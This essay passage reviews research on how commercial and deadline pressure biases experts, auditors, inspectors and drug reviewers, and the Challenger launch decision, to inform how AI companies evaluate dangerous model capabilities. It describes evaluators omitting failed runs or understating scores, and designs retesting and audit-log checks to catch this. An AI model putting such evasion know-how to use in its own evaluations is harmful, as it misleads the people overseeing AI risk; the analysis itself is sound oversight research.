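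The previous section suggested that pressure should matter most when the evidence is ambiguous. McAuliff and Arter tested something close to this in 2016 with 100 experts on how easily questioning can mislead a witness. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises the experiment, although its title is misleading. Acting for either the prosecution or the defence, the experts reviewed a police interview with a five-year-old girl. In one version the interviewer asked badly leading questions, and the other version was much better but still open to criticism. The experts planned testimony that favoured their side only for the better interview. Their ratings of the child's accuracy and of the interview's quality did not differ significantly by side in either version.

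So an expert can give an honest rating and still choose comments that help their side. An AI evaluator could likewise report the right score but leave out the server crashes, and an auditor who checked only the score would miss the omission.

### How a stake affects reading and rechecking

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested when the bias arises. Roughly ninety pairs of students took opposite sides in a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Everyone read the same file and guessed how much a real judge had awarded the injured motorcyclist, from nothing to $100,000, with a small bonus for an accurate guess. The pairs then tried to agree on a settlement. Half of the pairs learned their sides before reading the file, and the other half learned them afterwards.

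When students knew their side before reading, the motorcyclist's side guessed about $18,500 higher on average than the driver's side, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side after reading, the difference was about $7,000 and 6% failed to settle. Both groups had the same stake when they made their guesses, so the extra disagreement must have come from how they read the file. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information, and reports a similar bias in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. An AI evaluator usually knows the launch date before she opens the test logs, so she is in the same position as the students who knew their side first.

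A stake in the answer can also affect how soon people stop looking for evidence. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Ditto and Lopez had people judge a student's intelligence from unflattering information that they uncovered one card at a time. They could stop once they had reached a firm conclusion. According to the blog Decision Science News, people who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept searching for something nice to say.

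In another of their studies, which Decision Science News also describes, participants believed they were taking a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it changed colour. Some were told that a change meant they were healthy, others that it meant they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who took this as bad news took longer to accept the result, and about half of them retested themselves, compared with about a fifth of those who took it as good news.

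This is very close to what a team does when it reruns only the alarming safety tests, and it shows asymmetric scrutiny in people's behaviour rather than their stated opinions. But the objection about prior beliefs applies here too. A young person who feels well has good reason to think a strip showing a rare deficiency is faulty, and should test again even if she doesn't mind what the answer is. The experiment with the cards is harder to explain this way, because likeability is weak evidence of intelligence.

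### Risks that ended well

People can also become more willing to take a risk even when they don't want a particular answer. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) studied near misses, events in which chance helped to prevent a failure. In one experiment, business students, NASA staff and contractors rated an invented manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Because he was short of time, he had skipped a peer review and had not investigated a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission went smoothly. Others read that the flaw caused a problem after launch, and that the craft survived only because the sun happened to be in the right position. A third group read that the craft was lost. Participants rated the manager's decisions about as highly after the near miss as after the smooth mission, even though the near miss had shown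 that the flaw was real.

In a second experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, participants themselves chose between a safer and a riskier course. They all saw data on equipment failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier course more often.

This is partly rational, because a good outcome is some evidence of safety. Suppose an engineer thinks the chance of failure is equally likely to be 10% or 40%, so her overall estimate is 25%. One success should lower it to 22%, and ten successes should lower it to about 10.5%. One lucky escape therefore isn't enough to justify relaxing, though a long record of safe outcomes can be. Someone who already has good data on the failure rate should hardly change her estimate. The calculation also assumes that each success was a real test. If a company releases a model after a borderline result and six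 months pass without an attack, this is weak evidence of safety unless somebody tried to use the model in an attack and the company would have noticed.

The effect also depends on how people interpret a near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect. Both descriptions are true of the same event, and a company that needs to launch has a reason to prefer the first.

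### Taking a known risk to keep up with a rival

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online as rival AI companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more straight away. A race lasted at least five rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. For a player who chose Unsafe in every round, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

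In a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe would each earn about 59 units, while two who always chose Unsafe in the 90% version would each earn about 7 on average. Yet players in that version chose Unsafe about 56% of the time from the second round on. The figure was almost the same in the 60% version and rose to 64% in the 10% version. The versions ran in different months and attracted different mixes of nationalities, so risk may not fully explain the difference.

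Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported none of them. Players did not choose Unsafe significantly less at 90% risk than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. In the type of analysis they had registered, this link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

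The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. In the full analysis, players who were behind were clearly more inclined to choose Unsafe only when both sides had just chosen Safe, and this was statistically significant in only one of its two versions. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

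Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. The players knew exactly how big the risk was and had no ambiguous evidence to interpret, so their choice resembles an executive's decision to accept a known risk more than an evaluator's judgement about what 3 successes in 10 attempts mean.

### How well the findings hold up

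Some well-known findings about motivated reasoning have not replicated well. In one influential experiment, Kahan and colleagues gave more than a thousand Americans a table of numbers presented as data about either a skin cream or gun control. People who were good with numbers read the skin-cream table more accurately, but on gun control they split along political lines even more than people who were bad with numbers. Kahan and colleagues called this motivated numeracy and argued that people use their skill to defend what they already believe. Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, publicly committing to a method and an analysis beforehand, and found little support for the idea.

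There is now little reason to think that a company's most capable evaluators are the most biased, as they might be if motivated numeracy were real. But the other experiments don't suggest that skill protects people from bias either. Years of experience made no difference to the auditors' answers, and experienced forensic experts were no less biased than new ones.

Behavioural ethics, the neighbouring study of why people cheat and lie, has had a more serious problem. In 2021 the journal PNAS retracted a famous 2012 paper claiming that people are more honest when they sign a form at the top than at the bottom. The blog Data Colada had published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data in one of the paper's experiments. Two years later, Psychological Science retracted two more papers by one of the same authors over problems with their data. Bazerman, who worked on the experiments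 with auditors and agents, also co-wrote the 2012 paper, though the suspect data did not come from him. In 2020 he and his co-authors had published failed attempts to replicate its finding.

None of the experiments on judgement, near misses or racing described above is among those retracted papers, but the paper by Moore and colleagues contains at least one statistical error. It reports that the auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly according to who had hired them, with a p-value of .081, but the test statistic it gives implies about .046, which would normally count as significant. The error weakens the paper's own case, so it looks like carelessness. The result for agents is more secure, because a large gap appeared in two separate groups of participants.

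Before the forensic experiment, Murrie and Boccaccini had found the same pattern in real cases where experts on opposite sides scored the same offender, but lawyers picking sympathetic experts could also have produced it in those cases. Repeating the experiment may be difficult because it depended on deceiving a small profession that has now heard about it, and Boccaccini said the researchers were "pretty sure" the experts would never believe them again.

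### From one day's scoring to months of work

These experiments are strong evidence that training and a professional duty of impartiality are not enough to keep experts independent of whoever hires them. The size of the effect in an AI company is much less certain. Murrie and colleagues argued that they had probably underestimated the effect in real cases, because their experts spent fifteen minutes with the lawyer, while experts in real cases may deal with one for weeks or months. An AI evaluator may work with the product team for years. But she may have colleagues who check her work, and her reputation will suffer if a model she cleared turns out to be dangerous, whereas the experts in the experiment had no such worry because they would never see the files again.

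The experts also scored those files alone, whereas AI companies often rely on teams and committees. Averaging several opinions reduces random error but not a bias that everyone shares. On the Psychopathy Checklist, the random error in one expert's score is about 3 points. The average of nine independent scores would have an error of about 1 point, but if all nine experts believed they were working for the prosecution, their average would still be about 3 points higher than that of nine defence experts. Such a committee would be just as biased as its members, but more confident than any of them. Members with different stakes might correct one another, and members with the same stake might talk each other into denial, as in Bénabou's model. Because the experts worked alone, we can't tell from their scores how often either happens.

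No one in these experiments had to return to a case months after committing to a verdict, also. Suppose an evaluator decides in March that three captured accounts are harmless, and a new version of the model captures three more in June. If she calls the June result dangerous, people will ask why she didn't say so in March. Moore and colleagues suggest that people tend to adjust their beliefs to fit positions they have already taken, which would make her more lenient each time. But she might become more worried as similar results accumulate, and an experiment that lasts a day or less can't show which is more likely.

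## Field studies of inspectors, auditors and drug reviewers

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat earn their living from the factories they audit. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state regulator an audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its audit firm, which can't audit it for more than three years in a row. The auditors visit three times a year, for about a day each time, and measure pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney. A firm can lose its licence if it files false reports.

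Despite these rules, neither the regulator nor the factories thought the audits were reliable. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Auditors who charged so little were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

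The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year randomised trial at 473 plants. About half the plants kept the usual arrangement. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the rest, and a central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, regardless of the findings. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random fifth of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

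Near the end of the trial, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of plants that kept the usual arrangement, without warning the auditors. The table shows the results for particulates (mostly soot and dust) from these plants' boiler chimneys. The legal limit for these particulates is 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

| Particulate reading, usual arrangement | Auditors' reports | Independent checks |
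|---|---|---|
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |
| 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

The auditors placed nearly three-quarters of the plants in a narrow band just under the limit. The share of plants well below the limit was about the same in the auditors' reports and the independent checks, so almost all the extra plants the auditors placed in that band were really over the limit. Across all the pollutants, 56% of readings in the independent checks met the legal limits, and the auditors reported a further 29% as meeting them.

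### Why a cluster under the limit is evidence

Nothing physical changes at the 150-milligram limit, so honest readings should be about as common just above it as just below. If auditors are under pressure to pass plants, the easiest results to change are those slightly over the limit, and changing them leaves too many results just below it and too few just above. Suppose 100 results fall close to the limit and honest testing would put about 50 on each side. If 80 are below and 20 above, somebody has probably moved about 30 from above the limit to below it. An outsider can estimate this number without knowing what any auditor was thinking, but can't tell which 30 of the 80 results are wrong.

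A cluster can also have an innocent cause. A factory may buy just enough filtering equipment to get under the limit, or a regulator may have set the limit where most factories can just meet it. Duflo and colleagues could reject both explanations because the independent checks found no similar cluster. It is harder to rule out that factories ran more cleanly on audit days, since they knew when the auditors were coming but not when the colleges were. This might account for part of the gap between the two sets of readings. But factories in both halves of the trial knew their audit dates, so it doesn't explain why the auditors' reports changed so much under the new arrangement.

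Under that arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% across all pollutants. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of particulate reports fell in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% of independent checks. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new one. Honest firms replacing dishonest ones therefore can't fully explain the improvement.

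Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations under the new arrangement, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings that met the limits barely rose. The regulator rarely took severe action against plants slightly over a limit, but it threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, so accurate reports mattered most to the worst polluters.

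The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had its own effect. That evidence is weaker than the trial's main result, because every auditor in the new arrangement began receiving the pay at the same time.

If inspectors adjust results to meet a limit, the cluster of results just inside it should move when the limit does. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found a sharp drop in the number of cars with emissions results just beyond the legal threshold. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Owners could hardly have repaired so many cars overnight, so inspectors most likely adjusted their tests to the new limit.

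### Garages that compete for drivers

Commercial pressure on car inspectors comes from the drivers, who want their cars to pass. In New York State, private garages do the emissions tests and the state fixes the price, so a garage can't attract customers by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests by 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a lost customer could take thousands of dollars of repair work elsewhere.

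Bennett and colleagues counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates, adjusting for neighbourhood and for the cars' make, model, age and mileage. Each extra rival was associated with a rise of 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Since 7% of cars failed on average, this is equivalent to about one failure in eighty becoming a pass. The first rival had about three times the average effect. New garages, 40% of which closed within a year, responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

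This effect is small compared with the total amount of cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York that estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. A garage with no rival nearby still has reasons to please its customers, so the effect of one more competitor is probably only part of the effect of commercial pressure.

Garages in crowded districts might also have higher pass rates for other reasons, such as learning from their neighbours. To check this, the researchers looked at 442 garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and don't compete for customers. Pass rates at these garages fell by about 0.8 points for each additional garage nearby, a much larger change than at ordinary garages. This counts against the idea that crowding itself makes inspectors lenient, but it also suggests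 that fleets in crowded areas differ in ways the adjustments missed, so they are an imperfect comparison.

Better evidence comes from comparing cars on which cheating was easier and harder. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the car's computer has finished checking itself. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two of these indicators unset, and later cars with only one, so erasing the codes worked more often on the older cars. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for the older cars and made almost no difference for the later ones. The comparison includes all cars in both groups, not only those built just before and after the limit changed, so other differences between old and new cars may have contributed.

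The inspectors gained little personally from being lenient, since they earned hourly wages and undercover investigations had rarely found bribes. Bennett and colleagues also cite research showing that inspectors who change jobs adopt the pass rate of their new garage. Working for a particular side seems to be enough to sway judgement, as with the agents paid a flat fee in the laboratory. The closest parallel in AI is a market of outside testers competing for contracts from the companies whose models they test, where a tester known for strictness might lose work.

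### Drug approvals near a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether drug companies may sell a new medicine. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that in 1997 Congress shortened the standard review period to ten months and kept a six-month period for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that the FDA promised to decide on 90% of applications on time, and that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

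In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the New England Journal of Medicine on whether the FDA's drug review deadlines had made approved drugs less safe. According to the trade magazine MM+M, since 1993 the FDA had approved 97 drugs in the two months before a deadline, and 14% of them later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 other drugs.

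The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers, and one of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma, *On-deadline drug data disputed*). In the study's data, fewer than a third of drugs fell in the two-month window, so the two sides disagreed about basic dates.

Such a disagreement matters because the result depends on few drugs. The percentages correspond to about 14 drugs with serious problems in the near-deadline group and six or seven in the other group. If corrected dates moved four of the 14 to the other group, the rates would change from 14% and 3% to about 11% and 5%.

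Carpenter accepted that the FDA had found mistakes, but said the agency's own records also contained errors. He stood by the original conclusion after a reanalysis in which 88 drugs fell near a deadline and 15% of them had severe safety problems (KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). A later study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals cluster before deadlines and that drugs approved then have more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. The association held after the corrections, but the later study isn't a fully independent replication because it shares an author and much of its subject matter with the first.

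The drugs approved just before a deadline might have been more dangerous even if the deadline had no effect on the reviewers. Reviewers can approve an easy drug early, while a drug with worrying side effects takes longer and is more likely to reach the deadline. One way to test this is to look at drugs that the FDA approved after missing a deadline. If difficult drugs simply take longer, these late approvals should be at least as dangerous as drugs approved just before the deadline, but if rushing caused the harm, they should be safer.

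It's also unclear why a deadline would make reviewers lenient. The FDA had promised only to make a decision by the deadline, so a refusal would have met it as well as an approval. Reviewers may have had too little time to find the problems, or may have found it easier to approve a drug than to justify refusing it. An AI company's launch date gives reviewers a clearer reason to be lenient, because the company can meet it only if they reach a reassuring verdict.

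Even informal deadlines seem to affect drug reviews. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) used data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, and found that approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary of the work, regulators gave 18.64% of all approvals in December, more than twice the 8.5% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with significantly more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had rushed most.

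The surge in approvals appears in several countries, which helps to rule out some explanations. A feature of American law can't explain a surge before a Chinese holiday, and Cohen and colleagues found the pattern even where regulators had no quota or financial year-end to meet. They think regulators are rushing to meet their own targets for how much to finish before a familiar date. But reviewers could also be rushing to finish the paperwork for drugs they had already judged safe, which would explain the surge without any loss of quality. Only the extra harm suggests worse judgement, and that finding has the same weakness as the earlier one, because the drugs still under review in December may be the difficult ones.

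### Food inspectors late in the day

Food inspectors have no client to please or product to launch, but they do want to finish work on time. Ibanez and Toffel's *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020) examined thousands of food-safety inspections to see whether inspectors' schedules affected what they found. Inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. At that rate, the fourth inspection of the day would yield about 9% fewer violations than the first. Inspectors also cited 5.1% fewer violations when an inspection threatened to run past the end of their shift.

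Late inspections may also differ from early ones because kitchens change during the day and inspectors might leave the places they expect to be clean until last. Comparing visits to the same restaurant at different points in an inspector's day would account for some of these differences. Even if the effect is real, the count of violations can't show whether a tired inspector looked in fewer cupboards or saw the same problems but was more willing to leave them unreported. Either would be a problem for a safety team, but more staff would help with the first and might not help with the second.

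Ibanez and Toffel also found that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place with worse or worsening compliance. Seeing violations at one restaurant doesn't change conditions at the next, so the difference seems to come from the inspector's judgement, though neighbouring restaurants visited in succession could share a problem such as rats. An AI evaluator might similarly be stricter after testing an alarming model, or too relaxed after clearing five harmless ones.

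Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018) reports the much larger claim that better scheduling could prevent 19 million foodborne illnesses a year in the United States. This estimate is far less certain than the effect on citations, because a citation prevents illness only if the restaurant then fixes something that would have made someone sick.

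### Misreporting, bias or haste

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their reports were false. Measuring dust in a chimney leaves little room for interpretation, and someone who writes down a reading without taking one isn't making a judgement. The false reports also mostly disappeared when paying for accuracy and checking the results made lying unprofitable, so they were probably deliberate. An accuracy bonus did not make the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment impartial, but it was small and nobody's career depended on it, so the contrast with Gujarat is suggestive at best.

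The false passes in the emissions tests also look deliberate. Competition raised pass rates mainly where mechanics could easily erase fault codes, and a mechanic who erases them to pass a car he hasn't repaired knows he is hiding a fault. A few may have justified this to themselves by deciding that the fault was trivial or the rule too strict, but they would still have misled the state about the car.

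The drug and food studies give little reason to suspect that reviewers or inspectors lied. Their weakness is that haste, fatigue and biased judgement can all produce the same results. For example, a reviewer who runs out of time may miss a side effect even if she has no bias against finding it.

The field studies give stronger evidence that pressure changes official results than that it changes what honest people believe. This limits how far they apply to AI companies. Fabricating results is riskier for an AI evaluator than it was for an auditor in Gujarat, because the evaluator's colleagues can read her logs. But she also has much more discretion than someone measuring dust, and can lower a score without writing down anything she thinks is false.

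### What a study of AI evaluators would need

An equivalent study would need many comparable tests, each with a numerical cut-off that the company had fixed before seeing any results, such as the warning line of one success in three in the invented network test. Thresholds that depend on overall judgement would be unsuitable because they have no particular number for results to cluster under.

Detecting a cluster of results just below the line would take many tests. Suppose pressure moves a quarter of the results that would have been just above the line to just below it, turning an even split into 62.5% below and 37.5% above. Researchers would need about 100 results close to the line to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If one test in ten comes out that close, they would need about 1,000 tests, probably pooled from several companies. Each test would also need many more than ten runs,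 since ten runs allow only eleven possible scores.

Independent retesting is more efficient because it compares each reported score with another measurement of the same model. If each test has 100 runs and the true success rate is about one in three, chance alone would typically make two honestly reported scores differ by several percentage points, so one disagreement is weak evidence of misreporting. But averaging over 50 tests shrinks the random error to about 1 point, and a company that understated its scores by 3 points on average would be detectable. With only ten runs per test, the same precision would take 500 tests.

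The retesters should choose tests at random, as the colleges did in Gujarat. If they retested only scores just under the line, some retests would come out above it by chance and make an honest company look dishonest. They would also need a preserved copy of the exact model, and they shouldn't know the company's score or the launch date. The colleges never worked as auditors for the plants in the trial, and AI retesters likewise shouldn't compete with the people they check for contracts.

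Retesting an AI model is harder than remeasuring dust, because the score depends partly on the scaffold. Retesters who use the company's scaffold can check whether the company ran and scored the test fairly, but not whether a stronger scaffold would have raised the score. So for some of the tests, they should build their own scaffold and spend a fixed amount of time improving it. If they score higher than the company only on those tests, that would suggest the company hadn't tried hard enough to find the ability.

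None of this would show that pressure caused the gap. The most convincing test of that would be to assign evaluators at random, some under the usual arrangement and others whom the company neither chooses nor pays. If companies refused, researchers could compare the gap on tests in the last week before a launch with the gap on similar tests months earlier. Because each retest uses the same model as the test it checks, improvements to the model between those dates wouldn't by themselves widen the gap. A hurried team might still make more honest mistakes, but those should push scores up as well as down, unless the team fixes only the ones that make the model look dangerous.

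To separate lying from bias, the researchers would need an automatic record of every run, kept where the evaluators couldn't edit it. Runs that appear in the record but not in the report would suggest concealment if nobody can explain the omission. Asymmetric scrutiny is more likely if the evaluators disclosed and explained every exclusion but threw out successful runs for faults they tolerated in failed ones. A second group could then classify the same records without knowing the launch date. This would also catch cases where the company reported the score correctly but interpreted it leniently.

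## The space shuttle and Starliner: how anomalies came to be accepted

Accident investigators can question everyone who took part in a safety judgement, so they can trace a single decision in far more detail than was possible in the field studies. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, often called the Rogers Commission, found that engineers had argued against the launch the night before and that the joints had a long history of damage.

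Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Two rubber seals called O-rings closed each joint between booster segments, with the secondary O-ring as a backup for the primary one. The designers did not expect hot gas to reach either O-ring.

### How burned seals became acceptable

A 1977 test showed that the joint opened slightly when pressure rose inside the booster, which could loosen the seals, called O-rings. Some NASA engineers called the design unacceptable. According to the Presidential Commission, NASA did not accept their judgement, and Thiokol did not accept that the tests had revealed a serious flaw. Shuttles then began to come back with damaged O-rings.

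| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring | Shuttles kept flying |
| December 1982 | The secondary O-ring might not seal if the primary one failed | NASA reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived its own rule requiring one |
| February 1984 | Hot gas had burned O-rings again | Thiokol calculated that a burn could be at most 0.090 inches deep. A ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in the laboratory, so flights could continue |
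| January 1985 | Soot had got past primary O-rings on the coldest launch so far | Thiokol said that cold made this more likely, but that the condition was acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary O-ring had failed to seal and gas had burned the secondary one | In July, Marshall imposed a launch constraint, a formal hold on further flights, and then waived it for each of the next six |

NASA and Thiokol had technical reasons for most of these decisions, some of them respectable. But the Presidential Commission concluded that both organisations had responded to damaged seals by increasing the amount of damage they considered acceptable. In the invented network test, the equivalent would be raising the warning line from one success in three to one in two because a model had scored 40% and the last model with that score had caused no trouble.

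The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, criticized how NASA calculated its margins. When an O-ring had burned a third of the way to the point of failure, NASA claimed a safety factor of three. He replied that a safety factor should describe how much extra load a part can take without damage. The design did not allow for burning, so the burns were evidence that nobody fully understood the joint.

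Some people at Thiokol became very worried during 1985. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who worked on the seals, warned in a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center that the company risked losing a flight unless it made the joint its top priority. He still supported flying in normal conditions, because tests suggested the secondary O-ring could seal during the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

Jesse Moore, who ran NASA's human spaceflight, and Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, were in charge of the final launch decision, but neither knew about the launch constraint or the six waivers. Lawrence Mulloy, the Marshall manager who had signed the waivers, testified that everyone knew about the O-ring problem, but the Presidential Commission found no mention of the problem in several inches of readiness paperwork for Challenger.

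### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected about 22°F (−6°C) at the launch site overnight and about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any previous flight had been at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to move into place quickly. Boisjoly compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the primary O-ring sealed late, gas could get past it, and by then the joint might have opened too far for the secondary O-ring to work.

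In a first call at 5:45 pm, the engineers explained their concerns to Marshall. Judson Lovingood, a manager there, heard a recommendation to delay and suggested informing senior officials. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed more study and decided not to take them higher.

A second call began at about 8:45 pm. The engineers presented their charts, and Boisjoly described the soot from the January 1985 flight, which was jet black and extended a long way around the joints. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who managed Thiokol's booster programme, supported him.

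Someone on the call pointed out a weakness in the recommendation: soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had much more soot, but when the others asked him to quantify the danger, he lacked the data. He and a colleague had been trying to get better data on cold rubber since October.

Marshall's managers objected strongly. George Hardy, the deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying. He complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and testified that he may also have asked whether NASA would have to wait until April to launch.

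Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but both stopped when they saw they were getting nowhere. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then decided to recommend the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of it.

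At about 11 pm, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up. The Presidential Commission noted that no one had thought to invite a safety representative.

Half an hour later, Mulloy called Aldrich and warned him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the long argument about whether the boosters would work. Mulloy later testified that the seals were a matter for his own level of management because the launch violated no written rule about joint temperature. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that the senior officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

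### Having to prove that a launch is unsafe

Before every earlier launch, Thiokol had to defend its claim that the boosters were ready. Lund testified that the roles switched that evening, and that he didn't realise it until several days later. He and his colleagues had tried to prove that the motor would not work, and they couldn't. Boisjoly also felt that the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe.

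This reversal of the burden of proof could have decided the matter by itself. When Thiokol's managers came back on the line, they admitted that the data were inconclusive. That would be grounds for delay if those who wanted to launch had to prove it was safe, but not if those who wanted to wait had to prove it was unsafe.

Even someone who understood the danger perfectly could not have proved that the seals would fail. Challenger's boosters had six joints of this kind, and only one failed. Suppose each had a one in six chance of failing in the cold, independently of the others. Any particular joint would probably hold, yet the chance of at least one failure would be about 67%. Feynman made a related point when he questioned Boisjoly. If Boisjoly had proved that all the seals would fail, he would have been wrong, because five of them didn't.

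The engineers could, however, have made a stronger case from the flights NASA had already flown. The discussion that night covered only the flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather, and left out the undamaged flights, all of which had been warm. When the Presidential Commission looked at every flight, it found damage on all four at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would be about 1 in 300. Neither side made this comparison, so the omission looks more like an honest error than a biased reading. It also suggests that a team in a hurry may fail to collect the evidence that would meet a demand for numbers.

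### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman found that NASA's working engineers estimated that a shuttle would be lost around once in 100 flights, while managers gave figures as low as once in 100,000. He pointed out that at the lower rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not settle whether the risk of losing a shuttle on each flight was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, or 1 in 100,000, as managers did. A run of 24 successes has a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and an almost 100% chance if the managers were, so the record favoured the managers' figure only slightly. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, close to what the engineers had expected.

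Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' optimism. They may have wanted to reassure the government in order to protect NASA's funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure and been remarkably out of touch with their own engineers. The first would be close to deliberate concealment, while the second could be biased judgement, honest error or both. The numbers alone can't show which of these it was.

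### Management pressure or normal procedure

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation in order to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly also believed that the comments NASA's managers made on the call had put Thiokol's managers under a lot of pressure to launch.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find something similar when she began the research for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). At first she thought Mulloy had broken safety rules by issuing waivers. But she discovered that issuing a waiver was a formal procedure, with reviews and signatures, and that the people involved had followed it. She came to think that the managers had mostly obeyed the rules, and that this was a large part of the problem.

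Diane Vaughan's theory of normalization of deviance describes a five-step cycle. Engineers find a sign of danger, and the organisation formally acknowledges that the risk may have increased. The engineers then review the evidence, the organisation formally accepts the risk, and the shuttle flies. If it returns safely, engineers use the flight as evidence in the next review and judge new damage against the damage already accepted. The cycle can continue for years without anyone lying or knowingly gambling.

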